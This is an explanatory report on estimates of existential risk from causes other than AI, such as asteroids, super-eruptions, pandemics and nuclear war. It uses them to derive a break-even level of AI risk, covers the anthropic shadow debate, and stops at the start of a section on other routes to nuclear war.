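# Existential risk without AI: published estimates and the bar they set for AI's own risk

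## The comparison and the terms it uses

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends the human species or permanently destroys most of its future potential. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and asteroid impacts. Researchers have estimated the probability of each, though the evidence behind the estimates is very uneven. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also a candidate, but it differs from the others because an AI system far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe if its makers failed to control it, and could help prevent the other catastrophes if they succeeded. Some people conclude that humanity should accept a substantial risk from AI to gain that protection.

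That conclusion depends on how much danger humanity would face without AI. If the other dangers are small, AI has little to protect anyone from. Their estimated size therefore sets a bar that AI's own risk has to stay under for the argument to work.

The argument is older than today's AI systems, and the people who first made it were also among the first to warn about AI. Bostrom (2002), a philosopher whose paper first defined existential risk, thought it would be good to get superintelligence (an intellect well beyond the human level) early, because it would reduce other risks. It would shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive self-replicating nanomachines and the defences against them, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, also preferred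 AI to come before nanotechnology, because a civilisation that survived nanotechnology would still face AI, while one that succeeded with AI could use it on nearly any later problem. Both assumed that humanity would face superintelligence eventually, so they were comparing early AI with late AI. Bostrom developed the theme in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he weighs the dangers of waiting against the danger of superintelligence arriving.

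Critch and Krueger (2020), in the research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argued more modestly that safe and powerful AI could in principle automate preventive measures against other catastrophes. They gave this as a reason to work on making AI safe, and drew no conclusion about speed. People still make the argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records six chains of reasoning, from five speakers, that include the claim that superintelligent AI would solve humanity's existential threats.

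The comparison correctly treats doing without AI as dangerous too. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes the choice as one between risky paths, with no safe baseline. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes a similar point about technology in general. If any risky technology already exists, a stagnant world is still dangerous, and further development can lower the total risk. Much of the earlier work on growth and catastrophe assumed instead that a stagnant world would be perfectly safe. Working out how far developing AI would lower the total risk requires comparing estimates that measure the same thing.

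### What counts as a catastrophe

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A collapse from which civilisation never recovers therefore counts, even if people survive it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a similar definition in their conference slides, a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero.

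Extinction is narrower and means the death of all humans, though some surveys count a fall below 5,000 people. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity without ending it, but thresholds vary widely. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, lists one definition that starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage and another that starts at 10% of the world's population, which is about eighty times as many deaths. One major survey uses the 10% threshold and adds that the deaths must fall within five years.

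A war between the United States and Russia shows how mixing these categories can distort a comparison. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that such a war could kill more than 5 billion people, mainly through its effects on climate and harvests, but still judges it unlikely to cause extinction directly. Around three billion people would survive. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this war within a century is 10%, and that one such war in fifty would lead to extinction or permanent collapse. The war then carries a 10% risk of global catastrophe and a 0.2% risk of existential catastrophe. If AI carries a 3% risk of extinction, the like-for-like comparison is with the 0.2% figure, and AI's risk is fifteen times as large. Someone who used the 10% figure instead would conclude that AI's risk is less than a third of the war's.

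Bostrom observed in 2002 that, under the broad definition, a permanent failure to develop advanced technology would also count as an existential disaster, because it would cut off most of humanity's potential. Anyone who accepts this could classify a permanent ban on AI as a catastrophe, which would settle the comparison by definition before anyone had estimated a risk. If the comparison is to be about dangers such as war and disease, the background risk has to exclude forgone technology.

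### From yearly rates to century risks

Some estimates come as a rate per year and others as a probability for a whole century. A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in the coming year, given that it has not happened yet. (The period can equally be a month.) To turn an annual hazard p into a century risk, start from survival. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, the chance of getting through a hundred years in a row is (1 − p)^100, and the rest is the risk:

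century risk = 1 − (1 − p)^100

| Annual hazard | Annual hazard × 100 | Century risk by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.0115% | 0.0115% (about 1 in 8,700) |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 63% |

The figure in the top row is an upper bound on extinction from natural causes that ÓhÉigeartaigh reports and other researchers derived from the survival record of the genus *Homo*. Multiplying an annual rate this low by a hundred closely approximates the risk over a century. At 1% a year, the same multiplication would give a 100% chance of catastrophe, although more than a third of such centuries would pass without one.

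Economists often use a continuous version of the same calculation. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) adds up the hazard over time to get a total, H, and calculates the probability as 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. In reverse, the formula converts a background risk of 9% per century to a constant hazard of about 0.094% a year, or roughly 1 in 1,060.

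A risk of about 9% over a century can come from a constant annual hazard or from a rising one, such as 0.01% a year for fifty years followed by 0.18% a year for the next fifty. If protective AI arrived at the halfway point, the risk left for it to reduce over the remaining fifty years would be about 8.6% in the rising case and 4.6% in the constant one. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom expects the background hazard to rise as powerful technologies other than AI appear. A century figure alone doesn't show whether its author expects the same, so dividing it by a hundred doesn't reliably give today's annual risk.

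### State risk and transition risk

A state risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, arises once, during a particular change. The distinction appears to come from *Superintelligence*, according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. Asteroids pose a state risk because, without a way to deflect them, an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. Nuclear arsenals do too, because each additional year they exist is another year in which someone might use them. The first deployment of superintelligent AI is the clearest example of a transition risk, because its danger does not depend in any simple way on how long the change takes.

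Bostrom's 2026 paper illustrates the difference with a heart patient considering surgery. Without the operation, the small daily chance of a fatal attack adds up over time. The operation carries a larger risk over a few hours but, if it succeeds, removes most of the daily risk.

AI carries both a one-time risk, like surgery, and a continuing one. In Gan's model of an AI laboratory, training a stronger system carries a step hazard, and keeping a system in use carries a state hazard for every month it runs. Slower development in this model adds months of exposure to deployed systems and leaves the step hazard unchanged. A fair estimate of AI's risk therefore has to include both the transition and the years after it.

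Background risk accumulates over time, while the risk from an AI transition is treated here as fixed. If the transition carries a 5% risk and the background hazard is a constant 0.094% a year, the background risk is 0.9% over ten years, 9% over a century and about 61% over a thousand years. Over ten years, AI could not remove enough background risk to offset the 5% it adds. Over longer periods it could remove more, provided that the hazard would persist and AI's protection would last. Most published estimates cover a century or run to 2100, and that choice partly determines any conclusion based on them.

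Bostrom once thought that the state risks of the world before AI, which accumulate over time, were low relative to the step risk of AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on his book, gives this as part of the reason he disliked rapid progress in computer hardware. Someone who shares his judgement can accept that superintelligence would protect humanity and still see no reason to hurry towards it.

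### The break-even AI risk

Three quantities, all for the same period, define the bar. The background risk b is the probability of existential catastrophe from all causes other than AI. The removable share f is the fraction of b that advanced AI would eliminate if it did not cause an existential catastrophe. The AI risk a is the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe.

Without AI, the total risk is b. With AI, there are two ways to fail. AI causes the catastrophe, with probability a; or it does not, with probability 1 − a, and one of the remaining background dangers does. AI has by then cut those dangers to (1 − f)b. The total is therefore

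a + (1 − a)(1 − f)b

AI lowers the total risk when this is smaller than b. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in a gives a × [1 − (1 − f)b] < fb, and hence

a < fb / [1 − (1 − f)b]

The right-hand side is the break-even AI risk. When b is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the break-even risk is roughly fb, the background risk that AI would remove. The exact value is slightly higher because a catastrophe can happen only once, so the remaining background risk adds nothing in the worlds that AI destroys.

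If b is 9% and f is 50%, the numerator is 0.045 and the denominator is 0.955, so the bar is about 4.7%. With an AI risk of 3%, the total is 3% plus 97% of 4.5%, or about 7.4%, which is lower than 9%. With an AI risk of 10%, the total is about 14%, so building AI raises the overall risk. The philosopher Toby Ord puts this century's risk from unaligned AI at about one in ten, a figure that ÓhÉigeartaigh treats as partly guesswork.

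The bar can never be higher than b, the whole background risk. If AI removed every other danger (f = 100%), the formula would reduce to a < b, so on a count of catastrophes alone, protection cannot justify an AI risk larger than b. If natural hazards were the only background risk, b would be the 1 in 8,700 from the table, and even perfect protection could not compensate for an AI risk of 1 in 1,000, so most of the case for risky AI has to come from dangers that people create.

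The removable share, f, is the average share of each danger that AI would remove, weighted by the size of the danger. Suppose that pandemics made up 6 points of a 9% background risk and everything else made up 3, and that AI would remove 60% of the pandemic risk and 30% of the rest. It would remove 3.6 plus 0.9 points, or 4.5 of the 9, so f would be 50%. The same AI would have a lower f if pandemics made up less of the background risk. f also depends on when AI arrives, because AI cannot remove the risk of years that have already passed.

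The formula also compares AI with no AI for the whole period, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky were comparing AI now with AI later. A delay postpones AI's risk, which safety research might reduce in the meantime, so evaluating a delay requires a model of timing.

### What the count leaves out

The inequality includes only probabilities of catastrophe. It leaves out benefits such as cured diseases, greater wealth and longer lives, which can be large enough to change the conclusion. Bostrom's 2026 paper contains a simple calculation that includes longer lives. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then raises expected lifespan if (1 − a) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any AI risk a below about 97%.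 If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The gap between 97% and 4.7% comes from counting years of life for people who now exist, and has almost nothing to do with how dangerous anyone thinks nuclear weapons or pandemics are. Bostrom's calculation leaves out people who would otherwise be born later. In the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside for future work. His 97% therefore doesn't show whether AI would make humanity more likely to survive.

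A lower total risk would also not settle who may impose the risk from AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the argument that countries everywhere bear the risks of advanced AI while a small group of them, mainly in the Global North, produces those risks. The same complaint applies to nuclear arsenals, so a decision against AI would still leave people with other dangers they never agreed to. There is some evidence of what the American public wants on AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that developers should not build superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The polling was by the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer because it campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but the paper adds that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated it. An AI risk of 4%, which would pass the bar in the worked example, would hardly count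 as demonstrably safe.

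## Natural hazards: what the geological and survival records show

Natural hazards have the longest record of any part of the background risk. Asteroids, eruptions and disease have threatened people for as long as humans have existed, and humanity's survival limits how deadly those hazards can be. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) calculates that limit, and one of its results is 1 in 870,000 a year for the genus *Homo*.

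An estimate based on survival time covers every natural cause of extinction at once, including unknown ones. Adding up separate estimates for each known hazard would leave out any that nobody has thought of.

### The bound from survival

Suppose natural causes have the same probability, m, of ending humanity each year. The oldest fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so our species has lasted roughly 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long is (1 − m)^200,000, which falls quickly as m rises.

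| Annual probability m | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Extinction risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 485 million | 1.0% |
| 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in 1.6 million | 0.71% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 0.115% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% | 0.0115% |

If the annual risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat higher rates as all but impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so they hold that bound with what they call modest confidence.

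The 10% in the third row is the probability of surviving this long if the annual risk were 1 in 87,000. It isn't the probability that the risk is that high, which also depends on what rates seemed plausible beforehand. Someone who started out treating every rate as equally plausible would now be 90% sure that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000. Their average estimate would be 1 in 200,000 a year, or 0.05% a century. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate would have a higher estimate. The assumption of a constant rate matters less, because the same bounds would apply to the average of a varying rate.

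A longer record gives a tighter bound. Counting from a Moroccan fossil about 315,000 years old lowers the 10% bound to 1 in 137,000 a year, although the skull has some primitive features. Counting from the emergence of the genus *Homo* two million years ago gives a 10% bound of 1 in 870,000 a year and a near-certain bound of about 1 in 140,000.

The figure for the genus needs more care than the figure for our species, because the genus survived only through having at least one living branch at all times, and today it has just one. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000, but both are extinct. The choice of bound also affects the case for AI. Perfect protection against natural hazards could narrowly make up for an AI risk of 1 in 1,000 under the species bound (1 in 870 a century), but not under the genus bound. Both bounds favor the case for AI, since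 each is the highest natural risk that the survival record comfortably allows.

### Other species as a check

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their bounds with the extinction rates of other animals. Fossil-based estimates for mammals run up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, an annual risk of about 1 in 560,000 per species. Most are lower, and estimates for primates based on molecular family trees are roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Among hominins (humans and their extinct relatives), the median species left fossils spanning 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the record. A species that lasts about that long faces an annual extinction risk of roughly one in a million.

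All these rates are well within the bounds for our own species, but the highest mammal rate exceeds the genus bound of 1 in 870,000. *Homo sapiens* might face a lower extinction risk than a typical mammal because of its large population, wide range and varied diet, though large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with higher risk.

*Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, a study of modern extinctions, uses a background rate of two extinctions per century for every 10,000 vertebrate species. At that rate, an average vertebrate species has a 0.02% chance of dying out in a century, which lies between the two human bounds. All of this evidence is consistent with a natural extinction risk of a few hundredths of a percent per century, but not with a risk of 1%.

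### Modern conditions and unrecoverable collapse

The bounds apply only to hazards that are no worse now than they were for our ancestors. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the survival record does not reflect how natural hazards interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

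Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this limit but point out that the bounds remain informative. If modern conditions raised a natural risk to more than twice its bound, those conditions would account for most of the risk. It would then be largely human-made and belong with the estimates for nuclear war or engineered disease.

The survival record has a more serious gap for permanent collapse, because there was no civilisation to lose for most of the last 200,000 years. Hunter-gatherers survived eruptions, but that is little evidence about whether industrial society could. Farming is about 10,000 years old. If its survival somewhere in the world is the relevant record, the same arithmetic gives a 10% bound of about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3% a century, which is twenty times the bound on extinction. Nothing suggests that the true risk of permanent collapse from natural causes is that high,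 but the survival record can't rule it out the way it rules out a high risk of extinction.

### Event rates and lethality

The risk from a hazard is the rate at which it occurs multiplied by the chance that it ends humanity. Geologists and astronomers can measure the rate, with varying success, but the chance of extinction is mostly a matter of judgement. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected most of the intervals in the table below. The super-eruption figure comes from *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018). ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the survey-based asteroid figure and the upper end of the range for stellar explosions.

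| Event | Average interval | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Super-eruption | 17,000 years | 0.6% |
| Asteroid of 1 km or more, long-run rate | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid of 1 km or more, after sky surveys | not applicable | 1 in 120,000 |
| Asteroid of 5 km or more, long-run rate | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Flood basalt (a vast, prolonged outpouring of lava) | 20 to 30 million years | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 300,000 |
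| Nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst | 100 to 500 million years | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 5 million |

### Asteroids and comets

The geological evidence on asteroids comes from impact craters, but erosion removes old craters, so the record is incomplete. The Moon preserves craters far better, but most of its large ones date from an unusually heavy bombardment about four billion years ago, and geologists cannot date enough of the rest to work out a recent impact rate. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) plotted Earth's known craters by size and age and found no very large, recent ones. The obvious outlier was Chicxulub, left 66 million years ago by the ten-kilometre asteroid that most researchers blame for the extinction of the dinosaurs.

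Sky surveys have made the crater record much less important for estimating the risk in the coming century. The crater record gives an average rate for all the asteroids that might hit Earth, whereas surveys let astronomers find individual asteroids and calculate their paths. They have done this for about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across. If none of these is on course to hit Earth, the remaining danger comes from the other 5%, and 5% of the long-run chance of 1 in 5,000 is 1 in 100,000. That is close to the 1 in 120,000 in the table, which ÓhÉigeartaigh takes from Ord. The surveys lowered the estimated risk without deflecting any asteroids. They showed that this century is safer than an average one, and a future survey could in principle show the opposite.

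The survey figure does not cover comets. Ćirković and colleagues also mention a faint possibility that the searches have missed large, dark objects, in which case craters would be the only evidence of them.

Researchers are less sure what an impact would do. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that impacts throw up enough dust and sulphur compounds to seriously disrupt photosynthesis only about once every 15 million years. Some researchers think a one-kilometre asteroid would not cause a global catastrophe. Ord thinks a ten-kilometre asteroid would carry a high risk of extinction, although humanity might survive, while others expect that some populations would survive. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Baum would treat any asteroid above 100 metres as potentially catastrophic for the world, because nobody knows how easily an impact could bring down civilisation. That size is well below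 the one-kilometre threshold in the survey figure.

### Supervolcanoes

A super-eruption throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material. Rougier and colleagues estimate that one happens every 17,000 years on average, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years. The chance of one in a given century is therefore about 0.6%, with a range of 0.2% to 1.9%. Mason and colleagues had earlier estimated one every 45,000 to 714,000 years.

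The two estimates differ largely because the teams treated missing eruptions differently. Mason's team used 42 super-eruptions from the last 36 million years, a period so long that erosion and burial have probably hidden many others. Rougier's team started with 1,379 large eruptions of various sizes from the last 100,000 years. Even in that period, the number of recorded eruptions drops sharply further back in time, so for all but the largest sizes they used only the recent years for which the record looked complete. They also allowed for rounding, because recorded magnitudes cluster on whole numbers.

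They then fitted a single curve to eruptions of every size, so the estimate for super-eruptions depends partly on smaller, better-recorded ones. The database contains only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5 (a super-eruption starts at 8), and the curve suggests that perhaps eight more have yet to be identified. The method works if giant eruptions are larger versions of ordinary ones. Rougier's team acknowledge that if giant eruptions have a different mechanism, the smaller ones are a poor guide and the interval could be longer.

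The survival record limits how deadly super-eruptions can be. At a rate of one every 17,000 years, our species has lived through about a dozen. If the risk of extinction from eruptions is below 1 in 87,000 a year, at most about one super-eruption in five can be fatal to humanity. The genus bound reduces this to about one in fifty. The eruption rate exceeds all of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bounds on extinction risk except the most conservative, 1 in 14,000 a year, so super-eruptions cannot usually be fatal to humanity. They write that the rate exceeds even that bound, but it is slightly lower.

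The largest eruption of the last 100,000 years was Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Researchers once thought it had nearly ended humanity, and Ćirković and colleagues put the number of survivors at about 1,000. Later evidence has weakened that account. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological work showing that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and genetic work showing no population crash in most great apes at the time. A short, severe catastrophe followed by a quick recovery would still fit the evidence. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists doubt any single eruption could cause human extinction.

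Permanent collapse needs a separate estimate from extinction, because a super-eruption could ruin harvests around the world and none has happened since industrial societies arose. If, purely for illustration, one super-eruption in twenty caused a collapse without recovery, the risk from super-eruptions alone would be 0.03% a century, more than twice the genus bound on extinction from all natural causes.

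Flood basalt eruptions are far larger and can last for hundreds of thousands of years. Geologists think these eruptions played a significant part in three of the five great mass extinctions, but they are too rare to add much to the risk in any one century.

### Stellar explosions

A supernova or gamma-ray burst close enough to Earth could destroy much of the ozone layer and expose living things to harmful ultraviolet light. Ice cores and other deposits may hold traces of past explosions, but much of the evidence on how often they occur comes from observing galaxies like our own. Estimates range from one such explosion every 100 million years to one every 500 million, depending partly on the type.

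The chance that such an event would kill everyone is uncertain, but here the uncertainty hardly matters. Even if every five-kilometre asteroid, flood basalt, nearby supernova and gamma-ray burst were certain to end humanity, the combined risk would be about 1 in 43,000 a century, based on the shortest intervals these sources give for such events. That is well below even the genus bound. The assumption about lethality matters much more for super-eruptions and for the diseases discussed next.

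### Natural pandemics

Severe epidemics are much more common than large asteroid impacts. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population. A disease that killed 90% of people worldwide would still leave around 800 million alive. To reduce the population below 5,000, it would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity.

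No pandemic in the historical record has come near that level, so the record contains rates only for much smaller ones. Extending those rates upwards assumes that the same pattern holds for far worse diseases. That assumption is open to doubt because, to cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone, including isolated groups, and be almost always fatal or cause infertility on a similar scale. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to do this alone, though he thinks disease could contribute to extinction alongside other causes. Infectious disease played some part in 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

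The survival record is also a weaker guide to disease than to asteroids. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite Manheim's *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk* (2018) for the concern that a disease which once could have wiped out only a local population might spread much further through modern travel. Our ancestors' survival would then understate today's risk. Even so, for natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction, modern conditions would have to have raised the risk at least 14-fold above the most conservative bound, or 870-fold above the genus bound. Earlier humans also lacked modern medicine, which lowers the risk.

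### The observer-selection objection

The reasoning so far uses survival as evidence of safety, but nobody could have observed humanity's extinction. However dangerous the past was, anyone studying it now would find that their ancestors had survived. Ćirković and colleagues argue that the historical record therefore systematically understates the rate of catastrophes that kill all observers. They call the range of events that could not appear in our past the anthropic shadow.

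Their simplest example is an eruption on the scale of Toba that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and leaves humanity a 10% chance of survival. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have the eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets with anyone left to study the past, only 50, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their record. The true chance is one in two, 5.5 times as high.

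The gap grows as the event becomes deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record should give no confidence at all about an event that nobody could survive. Their example is vacuum decay, a speculative collapse of the quantum vacuum that would destroy the planet. They prefer a method Tegmark and Bostrom published in 2005, which uses the ages of planets and Earth's relatively late formation to infer a rate below one in a billion a year.

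The objection applies most strongly to hazards whose evidence comes from Earth's own past, such as super-eruptions. It applies less to asteroids and stellar explosions, because telescopes can find asteroids whether or not earlier impacts killed anyone, and astronomers can count explosions in galaxies too far away to threaten Earth.

### The test in the 2019 paper

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled the objection by supposing that early humans had to reach some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. They recalculated the bounds given that humans had reached this step before going extinct.

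In the first version, the step has the same chance of happening each year. The bounds barely change if the step usually happens quickly. If it usually takes far longer than 200,000 years, the 10% bound rises from 1.2 to 1.9 in 100,000 a year, raising the risk per century from about 0.12% to 0.19%. The near-certain bound rises by only about a fifth.

The effect is limited because a high extinction rate would also change when observers appear. Suppose that humans typically die out after 1,000 years and that the step to becoming observers takes a million years on average. The few populations that become observers will have taken the step unusually early, after about 1,000 years, so they would have a short past. A past of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate.

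This reasoning fails if observers cannot appear early. In the most extreme version, the step that produces observers always takes a fixed time. If that time is close to 200,000 years, every observer will find a past at least that long, whatever the extinction rate, so the record is almost useless for estimating that rate. Models with many successive steps, or in which the chance of observers appearing rises steeply over time, come close to the same result. The model with successive steps needs 16 of them to make a 200,000-year past typical at an extinction rate of about 1 in 14,000.

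Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups could develop more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the timing was probably not fixed. Their comparison with other mammals also helps, because the extinction of an unrelated species millions of years ago would have done little to prevent people from studying it now.

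### Thomas's reply

The Oxford philosopher Thomas (2024) goes further in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that the correction was unnecessary. Thomas accepts that people could not have observed their own extinction, but denies that this weakens their evidence. In Thomas's view, what someone should believe depends on the evidence they have, and humanity's long survival is itself evidence that fatal events are rare.

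Thomas compares two hypothetical studies of diet and heart disease. If a researcher seeks out 100-year-olds who follow a Mediterranean diet, the absence of fatal heart attacks among them is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose them for having survived. If the researcher had instead picked them at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for it. The anthropic shadow seems convincing if we liken humanity to the first group. Thomas argues that, for estimating risk, humanity is in the same position as a Martian who watched Earth from the start and could have seen humanity die out.

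In the eruption example, the factor of 5.5 correctly describes what survivors should expect to find if the true chance of an eruption is one in two. But it goes wrong when survivors, who don't know the true chance, try to infer it from the record. For example, survivors might look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, where each eruption leaves a 10% chance of survival. They can then compare a true chance of one in two per period with one in eleven.

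Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance of an eruption in each period is one in eleven than if it is one in two. Given survival, finding exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is one in two, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues emphasise. Together, these favour one in eleven by a factor of about 70. One in eleven is also the frequency in the record, so the simple estimate was right.

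Thomas finds a related mistake in the 2019 correction. It takes for granted that humans survived long enough to become observers, and counts only the rest of their survival as evidence. Reaching that point was also evidence of a low extinction rate, so the correction leaves out part of the evidence. When Thomas includes all of it, the extra term for the development of observers is the same for every extinction rate and drops out. This restores the original bounds, even in the version with a fixed timetable. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also argued against the correction, though its author was extremely uncertain.

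The argument depends on a disputed assumption about how people should reason from their own existence. Thomas assumes that someone who knows the chance of an event should normally set their confidence equal to it, even when the event affects how many people will ever live. Some theories of self-locating belief (belief about who, where or when one is) conflict with this in some cases, and he expects the point to remain controversial. But the assumption is hard to give up, because without it, how confident someone should be that an ordinary coin will land heads could depend on how the result would affect the future population.

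This disagreement matters less in practice than in philosophy. If Thomas is right, the 10% bound for our species stays at about 0.12% a century, and under the constant-chance correction it rises to 0.19%. Someone would have grounds for a much higher bound only if they rejected his argument and also believed that observers appear on a nearly fixed timetable. They would still have to explain why humans should die out so much faster than other mammals.

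## Nuclear war: accident histories and models of nuclear winter

Nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years, so survival is much weaker evidence of safety from nuclear war than from asteroids or volcanoes. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2.8% in every year since 1945, humanity would still have had a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a second nuclear war so far. At that rate, the chance of one over a century would be 94%. The survival record is therefore consistent with almost any rate that people seriously propose.

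Human extinction from nuclear war would also require several stages. The war would have to be large, its fires would have to lift soot high into the atmosphere, the soot would have to block enough sunlight to cause a worldwide famine, and the famine would have to leave no population able to sustain itself. The risk of extinction is the chance of war multiplied by the chance of each later stage, given the earlier ones. The historical data, on false alarms and crises, bear almost entirely on the chance of war. Estimates of soot and famine come from computer models, while estimates of the war's size and the fate of the last survivors rest mostly on judgement.

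### One war and many near misses

Luisa Rodriguez, in an analysis for the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2019), counts one nuclear war in 74 years, or about 1.4% a year. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, give several reasons to distrust such a figure. When the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, no other country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attacker today would usually have to fear nuclear retaliation, which suggests a lower rate. But several later incidents might have turned into nuclear wars, which suggests a higher one. Baum and his colleagues also raise the observer-selection objection, but it has less force here because most nuclear wars would leave billions of people to remember them.

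Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents, including the Second World War. One of the most famous took place during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when US forces dropped depth charges to bring a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the commander ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit the launch. By others, Arkhipov helped calm the commander, but the submarine was never close to firing.

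Specialists disagree in the same way about the whole list. Some think many of the incidents came very close to nuclear war, while others think no incident since 1945 has. Rodriguez notices that many of the false alarms ended like one in 1960. US early-warning systems detected the rising moon and reported a Soviet missile launch with 99.9% certainty, but officers dismissed the report when no other system confirmed it. She takes this pattern as very weak evidence that the safeguards work.

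### A fault tree for false alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used near misses to calculate an annual probability of a war in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They built a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

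Their model is based on the American warning procedure, and they assume that Russia's is similar. When one sensor system detects a possible launch, operators confer to investigate. This happened between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second type of sensor confirms the launch, more senior officials confer to assess the threat, which happened twice in some years and not at all in others. The most serious alarms go to the president, who has to decide whether to fire before the incoming missiles arrive. There is no public record of an alarm reaching that level in the United States. Barrett and colleagues know of one Russian equivalent, in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine and Russia's leaders chose not to respond.

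In calm periods, the model requires both satellites and radar to indicate an attack. During a crisis, a single alarm that operators fail to explain in time can be enough. In the model, a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis has a yearly chance of between zero and 6%, most likely 2%, and lasts 13 to 30 days. Crises therefore take up about half a day per year on average, but they account for roughly half of the total risk.

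The median result is 0.9% a year and the mean is 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the median falls to 0.3% and the mean to 1%. The means are higher than the medians because a few combinations of inputs produce very high risks.

Much of this uncertainty comes from steps that have never occurred. For these, Barrett and colleagues first treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the historical record. If leaders have faced n alarms and never launched, this method gives an average launch probability of 1 in n + 2, or one in three after a single alarm. Because so few serious alarms are on record, the starting assumption strongly affects the estimate.

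Under the same method, a longer list of near misses does not automatically mean a higher risk. Each additional incident is another occasion on which war could have started but didn't, so it lowers the estimated chance that any one incident leads to war. If all 59 post-war incidents on Baum and colleagues' list were equally dangerous, the method would give each a 1 in 61 chance of becoming a war, and an overall rate of about 1.3% a year. With ten times as many incidents, the rate would be 1.4%. Near misses change the estimate only if someone can judge how close each one came to war, and specialists disagree about that.

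Barrett and colleagues compared their result with the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, when the systems in their model were in place and no inadvertent war occurred. That record is a weak check, because a standard statistical test on it would reject only a best estimate above 8% a year. They also acknowledge that their false-alarm data were about thirty years old, that some inputs are probably too high, and that the model omits many ways the system could fail.

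### Other routes to war

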